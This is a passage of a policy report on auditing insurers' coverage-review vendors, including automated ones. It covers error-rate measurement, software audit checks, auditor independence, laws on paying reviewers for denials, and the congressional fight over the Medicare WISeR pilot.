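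The result also depends on which rules the auditor applies. One insurer had required an X-ray before a CT scan, although Medicare's policy says there is no general rule that other tests come first. CMS told the inspector general that insurers could add evidence-based criteria that did not "contradict" Medicare's. The 13.3 percent therefore covers denials of care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered, some of which CMS might have considered permissible. CMS agreed to issue clearer guidance.

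CMS also replied that Medicare Advantage's 9.5 percent denial rate for payment requests was comparable to traditional Medicare's, according to a legal summary co-written by Pandya. But two programs with the same denial rate can make very different numbers of mistakes.

The measurement is now more than seven years old, so it is weak evidence about today's software. The inspector general's 2026 reports count denials and appeals from June 2024, but the inspector general did not decide those cases again. The industry group Better Medicare Alliance says even those data are outdated. It told MedCity News (2026) that insurers have since dropped more than 15 percent of prior authorizations in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general plans to review a new sample of case files on care after a hospital stay, which could provide the first direct comparison with 2019.

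### A program that samples both kinds of decision

Unemployment insurance in the United States has had a permanent audit of approvals and denials since 2001. Every week, each state draws random samples of the benefits it paid and the claims it denied. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* requires the ten states with the smallest workloads to sample at least 360 paid claims a year, and the others at least 480. Each state also checks 450 denials a year, 150 each for too little past pay, the reason for leaving a job, and other grounds.

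Besides rereading the file, investigators contact the claimant, the employer and others, so they can find a denial that looked correct in the file but rested on a false statement or a missing record. The department calculates one rate for all improper denials and another that leaves out those the state or an appeal had already corrected. A coverage audit could calculate both rates to show how many mistakes appeals miss.

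Between 9 and 19 percent of denials were improper in the decade to 2023, according to *Workers Denied*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. The rate includes denials caused by employers' mistakes, so it doesn't measure only how well the agencies judged the evidence.

The program shows that large-scale audits of denials are practical. States sampled nearly 24,000 denials for the 2024 reporting year, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives instructions for completing the next year's cases. But a sample of 150 denials of one kind can estimate a 10 percent error rate only to within about 5 percentage points. Denials are also sampled separately, so investigators know that the state denied the claims they are reviewing. The states run these investigations themselves, and SNAP's history shows how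 self-auditing can go wrong when money depends on the results.

### What disagreement does to the error rate

An audit measures a vendor's denials against clinicians' judgments as if they were always correct, but clinicians make mistakes. If 100 of a vendor's 1,000 denials are wrong and a clinician misjudges one case in ten, in either direction, the clinician will correctly flag 90 of the wrong denials and incorrectly flag 90 of the 900 correct ones. The measured error rate will be 18 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. For an excellent vendor with a true rate of 2 percent, the measured rate would be almost 12 percent.

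If *w* is the true share of wrong denials, *f* is the share of correct denials that clinicians flag by mistake and *m* is the share of wrong denials they miss, the audit will report

w(1 − m) + (1 − w)f.

An auditor who knew *f* and *m* could solve for *w*, but measuring *f* and *m* would require cases whose true answers are certain. Taking the majority view of three clinicians helps. If their mistakes are independent, the reported rate in the first example falls from 18 to about 12 percent. Clinicians with similar training may make the same mistakes, though, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

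The inspector general's method favored the insurers, because one physician could confirm a denial but it took three to find that denied care had been necessary. The method therefore rarely faulted a correct denial but probably missed some wrong ones, so the 13.3 percent figure may be too low on questions of medical judgment.

Two official checks on Medicare's recovery auditors can give quite different results. Each month, an independent contractor reviews a random sample of the claims in which the auditors found an error, according to HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy*. For fiscal year 2013, the contractor put their accuracy at 96.4 percent, RevCycleIntelligence reported, but providers got 9.3 percent of all the auditors' findings overturned on appeal. If every overturned finding was a mistake, accuracy could not have been above 90.7 percent. The contractor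 may have been too lenient, the appeal judges may have been too generous, or providers may have won with new evidence. Because the contractor samples only claims in which the auditors found an error, its score also doesn't measure how often they wrongly let bills pass.

Disagreement among clinicians distorts comparisons less than it distorts individual rates. If the same clinicians, with the same one-in-ten error rate, read cases from two vendors whose true rates are 10 and 20 percent, they will report 18 and 26 percent. Both figures are too high and the gap is too small, but the ranking is right. A buyer should therefore trust differences between vendors, or between years, more than any single rate.

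Publishing split decisions also helps. An audit could report that all three clinicians rejected 6 percent of denials and that two of the three rejected another 7 percent. Penalties are easier to defend for the unanimous rejections, but the split ones still matter because a vendor that makes its model stricter will mostly change decisions in cases where doctors disagree.

### Checks that only software makes possible

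An annual audit could miss a threshold that a vendor raised in October and lowered in December. Auditors can check software more quickly because they can give it the same request twice.

The auditor can give the system **test cases**, which are requests whose answers clinicians have already agreed on. This can catch broken rules, like the fault that put a therapist out-of-network, but it can miss a change in the threshold if all the cases are easy. A request with a 98 percent chance of meeting the rules passes whether the threshold is 0.25 or 0.92, and one with a 5 percent chance fails at both. The set needs borderline cases too, even if clinicians disagree about them, because the auditor is checking whether the system's decision changes. It also has to stay secret, or the vendor could tune the system to pass.

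After every update, the auditor **re-runs a fixed set of past requests** through the old and new versions. In the earlier EviCore example, the auditor would see that the new version sent 240 more of every 1,000 requests to people, before any patient received a denial. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor would have to run each case several times and compare the proportions.

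A log of changes records the date of each change, the old and new setting, the reason, who approved it and the result of the rerun. The log has to cover guidelines, document requirements and instructions to language models as well as thresholds. It should also include staff targets, because a log of software changes alone would not have shown naviHealth's tighter length-of-stay target.

A buyer can reserve the right to inspect the model's settings, or it can hold them itself so that the vendor has to ask before changing anything. Holding the threshold isn't enough, because if the vendor retrains its model and typical scores fall by 10 points, more requests will drop below the same threshold. Control of the settings protects patients only if the buyer wants correct decisions, since an insurer could use it to demand more denials.

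The buyer can send a random group of new requests to a second reviewer who earns nothing from savings. If the vendor and the second reviewer each decide 1,000 requests, and the vendor denies 20 percent while the second reviewer denies 12 percent, the 8-point gap is far too large to be chance. The buyer can then tell that the vendor is stricter without knowing which decisions were right. This audit also covers work that rereading a file can't show, such as whether the reviewer phoned the doctor's office for a missing note.

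Buyers and researchers already use parts of this list. The table gives the nearest public examples.

| Check | Nearest public example |
|---|---|
| Test cases | Wu and colleagues' simulated cancer patients, in a research study |
| Comparison before and after a change | UnitedHealthcare's internal trial of a model in 2021, which recorded more denials |
| Log of changes | UnitedHealthcare's committee minutes, which became public through a Senate inquiry |
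| Control of the settings | EviCore's clients, who could ask for more approvals or more human review |
| Second reviewer for a random group | Unemployment insurance and Medicare's recovery audits, but only after the decision |

Most of these examples fall short of what an outside auditor would need. UnitedHealthcare ran its own trial and kept its own minutes, and EviCore reportedly didn't always tell its clients about changes. Contracts between insurers and vendors are mostly private, so it is unclear how many contain stronger terms. CMS does not seem to have published error rates from its audits of the WISeR companies.

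### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. Auditors needed certification, could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

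Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant.
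- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but when the engineers measured the same plants, they found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

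The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all the pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so it can't be explained by the better-paid work attracting more honest people. The plants also began to pollute less, especially the dirtiest ones, probably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

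The experiment tested the random assignment, the central fund, the repeat readings and the accuracy pay together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants did the hiring. They also cite a study comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first had more business at stake.

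This is a reason not to let a coverage-review vendor hire its own auditor. The insurer is also a poor choice to hire the auditor, because it keeps most of the money from a wrong denial and might not rehire an auditor who found many. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every insurer and vendor, assign auditors at random and pay them a flat rate from those fees.

The cost looks manageable. CMS paid its recovery auditors an average of $158 per review. At that rate, having three clinicians each read 385 denials and 385 approvals would cost about $365,000 per vendor, and repeating a fifth of the work would add about $73,000. Specialist physicians would probably charge more.

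Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. An engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument, but a second clinician reviewing the same request can only give another opinion. Paying auditors to match that opinion could teach them to guess what most doctors would say. It seems safer to pay clinicians a flat fee, recheck some of their cases and stop using clinicians who often misjudge requests on which everyone else agrees.

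## What does the law say about paying reviewers for denials?

US law forbids paying reviewers for denials in some programs and requires it in others. A federal regulation bars Medicaid's private health plans from giving review companies an incentive to refuse necessary care, while a federal statute requires Medicare to pay its recovery auditors a share of the money they recover. Many of the bans have a large gap because they limit what a company pays its staff but not what the company itself earns.

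### Two federal bans

Most people on Medicaid belong to managed-care plans, which the state pays a fixed amount per member. The main rule for these plans is in *Coverage and authorization of services*, a section of the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. Each state's contract with a plan must provide that pay for "individuals or entities" doing utilization review gives them no incentive to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary services. "Entities" includes companies, so the ban also covers a vendor's fee.

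A share of savings can give a vendor an incentive to deny necessary care, even if the vendor or the contract describes it as a reward only for refusing unnecessary care. In the earlier example, the vendor could gain from denying requests that it knew met the rules. By the same reasoning, a savings share might comply if the contract also charged the vendor enough for each wrong denial to remove that incentive. The regulation doesn't explain how a state should decide whether such a contract complies. It also doesn't address the plan's own incentive to spend less on care.

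The federal rule for employers' disability plans is narrower. Under the eCFR's *Claims procedure*, a plan may not base decisions about hiring, pay or promotion on how likely "any individual" is to support a denial. The Labor Department explained in the Federal Register (2016) that a plan can't pay a claims reviewer a bonus for each denial, or choose a medical expert for a record of favorable results in disputed cases. The rule also covers decisions by an outside vendor's staff. The plan has to use its contract and regular monitoring to make sure the vendor doesn't reward them for denials.

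The rule on paying reviewers doesn't limit the fee that the plan pays the vendor. A vendor paid a share of the savings could give every reviewer a flat salary, comply with the rule and still profit from a stricter threshold for approval. Employers' health plans have a similar rule under the Affordable Care Act, so they probably have the same gap.

Insurers told the Labor Department that the new protections were unnecessary and would raise costs, but one commenter wanted medical consultants to certify that no more than 20 percent of their income came from reviewing files for insurers and disability plans. The department declined to set such a limit, partly because the health plan rule had none. It also wrote that an insurer's conflict of interest could influence highly automated decisions as well as human ones.

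### State laws on review companies

Kansas has one of the broadest bans. The Kansas Legislature's *Unlawful acts; penalties* (2024) bars both review companies and individual reviewers from accepting pay that depends "in any way" on how often they deny requests or on "costs avoided by denial". The second condition almost exactly describes a share-of-savings fee.

The fines are only $500 to $1,000 per violation. A vendor paid 25 percent of the savings earns $1,250 for denying a $5,000 treatment, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep $250 even if the state counted each denial as a violation. The state insurance commissioner's power to suspend or revoke the company's certificate is a much stronger deterrent.

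FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 27* contains a similar ban on basing a review company's pay on how much care it denies or how far it reduces later claims. Nebraska's version, in FindLaw's *Utilization review agent; compensation*, forbids pay based on the company's "volume of denials" and bars the company from rewarding or penalizing medical reviewers on that basis. A vendor might argue that a fee set as a percentage of savings depends on dollars rather than the volume of denials, but the Kansas wording leaves less room for that argument.

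California bars health insurers from basing a claims reviewer's pay on a percentage of the amount cut from a claim, or on the number or cost of denials, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*. The ban covers any "person" the insurer retains to review claims. The code's general definition of "person" includes corporations, so the ban probably covers a vendor's fee.

The Texas Legislature's *Insurance Code* instead regulates staff incentives, forbidding a review company to base its employees' and agents' pay, job conditions or performance standards on the volume of denials or on reductions in length of stay. The ban applies to practices "inconsistent with this chapter", so a company could argue that its own practices are consistent with the chapter. The ban doesn't mention the fee an insurer pays the company.

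| Law | Limits the company's own fee? | Limits individual reviewers' pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid managed care | Yes | Yes |
| Employers' disability plans | No | Yes |
| Kansas | Yes | Yes |
| Indiana | Yes | Not specifically |
| Nebraska | Yes, if it depends on the volume of denials | Yes |
| California | Probably | Yes, for people the insurer retains |
| Texas | No | Yes |

These laws are harder to apply to risk contracts, in which the vendor takes on the cost of care. Such a vendor gains when it denies a request, but it also gains when patients stay healthy or doctors charge less. The Kansas phrase "in any way" might cover such a contract, while a ban on pay for the "volume of denials" might not. Texas explicitly lets health maintenance organizations give the doctors who treat their members a share of the savings from avoiding unnecessary care.

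State bans also leave out a large part of the market. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans and exempts many employers' self-funded plans from state insurance law. For example, the Texas ban on length-of-stay standards probably didn't cover naviHealth's targets, which seem to fit its wording but applied to Medicare Advantage patients.

### Where federal law calls for contingency fees

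Section 1893(h) of the Social Security Act, which Congress added in 2006, authorizes the permanent Medicare recovery audit program. It requires Medicare to pay the auditors on a contingent basis for collecting overpayments, and only from the money they recover. CMS therefore can't switch these auditors to a flat fee unless Congress changes the law. The Affordable Care Act extended the model to Medicaid in 2010, although many states have exemptions.

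The law can therefore require a state to pay one company a share of the Medicaid overpayments it recovers, and also to make sure that its managed-care plans don't reward another company for denials. A reasonable argument for the difference is that a wrong denial before treatment can stop the care, while a recovery audit happens after the patient has received it.

Under WISeR, CMS pays a similar fee for reviews done before care or payment. The recovery audit statute would not have authorized this fee, because refusing a request recovers no money. CMS relied instead on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets the health secretary test "innovative payment and service delivery models" that could cut spending without lowering the quality of care.

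Section 1115A also allows the secretary to waive parts of Medicare law for a test. In its notice announcing the pilot, CMS waived provisions that might limit prior authorization or restrict who performs it. The agency said it didn't need to waive any fraud and abuse law. It listed the vendors' share of averted spending as part of what the pilot would test.

It is debatable whether Congress meant "payment models" to include ways of paying reviewers, since most people would think first of new ways to pay doctors and hospitals. But the phrase is broad, and section 1115A bars courts from reviewing which models the secretary selects or how the secretary designs them. A direct legal challenge to the fee would therefore be difficult, even if the argument against it is good.

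### Judges, tax auditors and the Constitution

A constitutional challenge would start with *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, the mayor of an Ohio village tried and convicted a man for possessing alcohol and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs on top of his salary, which he would not have received if he had acquitted the man. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the mayor had a direct financial interest in it. It was enough that such a payment could tempt an average person to be unfair, and the defendant did not have to prove that the $12 had changed the verdict.

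*Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) concerned private insurers that processed Medicare claims for the government and chose the hearing officers who made the final decision on some disputes. Patients argued that these officers could not be impartial. The Supreme Court disagreed, largely because the insurers paid claims with federal money and the government covered the officers' salaries, so neither the insurers nor the officers stood to gain from a denial.

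A WISeR company also spends federal money, but it gains from a denial. For the $5,000 service described earlier, it could earn $1,125 if the denial stood and nothing if it approved the request. In that respect, it is closer to the mayor in *Tumey* than to the insurers in *McClure*.

The government would have good replies. The mayor was a judge in a criminal trial, while a WISeR reviewer makes a first decision that a doctor can eventually appeal to officials with no stake in it. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a Labor Department office to benefit from the penalties it sought, because its official acted more like a prosecutor and a separate judge could hear the dispute. The comparison to a prosecutor fits recovery auditors better than WISeR companies, because Medicare's claims contractors have to follow a WISeR company's decision.

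The government could also make the weaker argument that the clinicians who sign denials earn ordinary salaries. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court found a trial before a mayor unfair even though the fines he imposed went to the village rather than to him. The Court also held that the chance of a fair trial later did not cure the problem.

Perhaps the greatest obstacle is *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999), a case about utilization review for injured workers in Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court held that the workers had no constitutional right to payment for a treatment until they showed it was reasonable and necessary. The government could argue the same about a Medicare patient whose request is still under review. The Court also held that the private insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment. WISeR companies are easier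 to tie to the government because CMS hires them to decide claims for a federal program.

No court seems to have ruled on whether WISeR's fee violates due process. The comparison with *Tumey* is strong, but the available appeals and the *Sullivan* decision make the outcome hard to predict.

Private insurers face a weaker rule. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an insurer has a conflict of interest if it both decides and pays claims under an employer's disability plan. The insurer can still do both, but according to the Federal Register, courts must consider the conflict when they review a denial.

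State courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that offends public policy. In *Sears, Roebuck v. Parsons* (1991), the Georgia Supreme Court refused to enforce an agreement that gave a private tax auditor a share of the tax collected through its work. The court thought that a company with a stake in the amount could not be trusted to recommend fair assessments, even though public officials issued them. Of the cases, this is the most similar to a review vendor whose denials need someone else's signature, but the ruling applies only in Georgia and could not override a federal statute that requires contingency fees.

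### Laws that require a human decision

Recent state laws on AI in coverage review mostly govern who makes the decision. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a physician or another qualified professional to deny coverage on medical grounds. It also requires insurers' software to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients.

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarizes similar laws in other states. Arizona requires clinical staff to review each denial individually and forbids medical directors to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland bars insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm's determination. In March 2026, Indiana passed a bill requiring a person to read the patient's record before an insurer automatically moves a claim to a cheaper billing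 code on medical grounds.

The strength of such a law depends on small differences in wording. In Nebraska, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for a denial, according to Counsel Stack's *Nebraska Statutes* (2026). A company could argue that a doctor's quick signature satisfies that test. Texas goes further and bars review companies from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Its definition of an automated system includes those that only suggest or recommend a decision. But if software approves the easy requests and sends the rest to people without a recommendation, the company can probably still raise the threshold for approval so that more cases go to people. The Texas law also exempts fraud detection and administrative support, and companies may disagree with the state about what those include.

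These laws may make denials more expensive to issue, but the vendor still earns its fee when a denial stands. A vendor could comply with SB 1120 and earn 25 percent of every dollar it saved, unless California's older law on claims reviewers' pay prohibits it.

Nebraska is an exception. Its 2025 law, LB77, deals with AI in one section and bans pay based on the volume of denials in the next, according to a committee statement from the Nebraska Legislature. The law also lets the state's insurance department audit a company's automated system at any time, itself or through an outside firm. Texas gives its insurance commissioner a similar power to inspect. A state could use these powers to request the rerun tests and change logs described earlier, which would reveal more than a clinician's signature on a denial.

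These laws may not help patients in WISeR. The Texas law on review companies doesn't cover federal contracts to review Medicare patients' care, so Cohere, which reviews WISeR requests in Texas, appears to be exempt from the state's limits on AI and its rule on staff pay.

### The fight over WISeR

Opponents in Congress have challenged WISeR under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and lets Congress cancel the rule by a simplified procedure. The health department never sent Congress the WISeR notice. In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the department should have.

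GAO's decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 12, 2026) concluded that the notice was a rule. The health department had told GAO that the notice was only guidance, that companies joined voluntarily, and that Medicare's coverage requirements were unchanged. GAO answered that doctors in the six states had little choice about taking part, and that until then only a small share of bills had been reviewed before payment.

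GAO also relied on a 1982 appeals court decision about home health agencies that had lost the right to send their Medicare claims directly to the government. The court held that changing who decides a claim can substantially affect people's rights. WISeR moved decisions from contractors that are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews to companies that earn more when Medicare pays less. GAO concluded that this change, together with the new technology, could affect which claims succeed.

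The decision did not find that the fee was illegal or that it had caused wrong denials. GAO wrote that the effects on coverage decisions were still unclear and acknowledged that CMS required clinicians to make the final denials. GAO had to judge what effects the notice could have, because agencies are supposed to submit a rule before anyone knows its results.

The GAO decision gave opponents a way to force a vote even though the health department still hadn't submitted the notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*, Congress treats a GAO opinion of this kind as a substitute for the missing submission once the Congressional Record publishes it. The Record published this opinion on May 14.

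Some Republicans have supported ending the pilot. On June 9, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. In *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, Olsen (2026) described the vote as another sign of lawmakers' concern about delays. But on July 16, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to cancel the pilot.

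The House bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running. Hanson reported in November that this law expires on December 11, 2026, and that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. There seems to have been no later vote on the pilot.

Supporters argue that traditional Medicare pays for too much care that patients don't need. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending. It says it chose services with evidence of fraud, waste or low value, and excluded those where a delay would pose a substantial risk to patients. It also promises to hold the companies accountable for accuracy and speed. On this view, canceling the pilot after a difficult start would end a useful experiment before its results are known.

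That is a better argument for testing prior authorization than for testing the fee. CMS picked states that it can compare with others under the same claims contractors, which should help it measure the effect of the pilot as a whole. But because all six companies earn the fee, the comparison can't separate the fee's effect from the rest of the pilot's.

The American Medical Association told CMS that paying companies based on how many services they deny creates a clear risk that patients will lose necessary care. It also warned that outdated or biased training data could lead to wrong denials. Doctors have a financial interest in Medicare paying for these services, but the point about incentives is still valid.

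The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued over CMS's records but, as Crowell & Moring points out, did not ask the court to stop the pilot, so the lawsuit won't settle the dispute.

Congress's two main options are a funding ban and a resolution under the Congressional Review Act. A funding ban would last only as long as the spending law that contained it, but the president would have to veto the whole bill to save WISeR. A resolution would cancel the notice and stop CMS from issuing a substantially similar one unless a new law authorized it. The resolution would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the period for using the simplified Senate procedure will probably have ended by the time Democrats take control. Either measure could also end prior authorization for the WISeR services. Congress could instead keep the reviews and change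 how Medicare pays for them.
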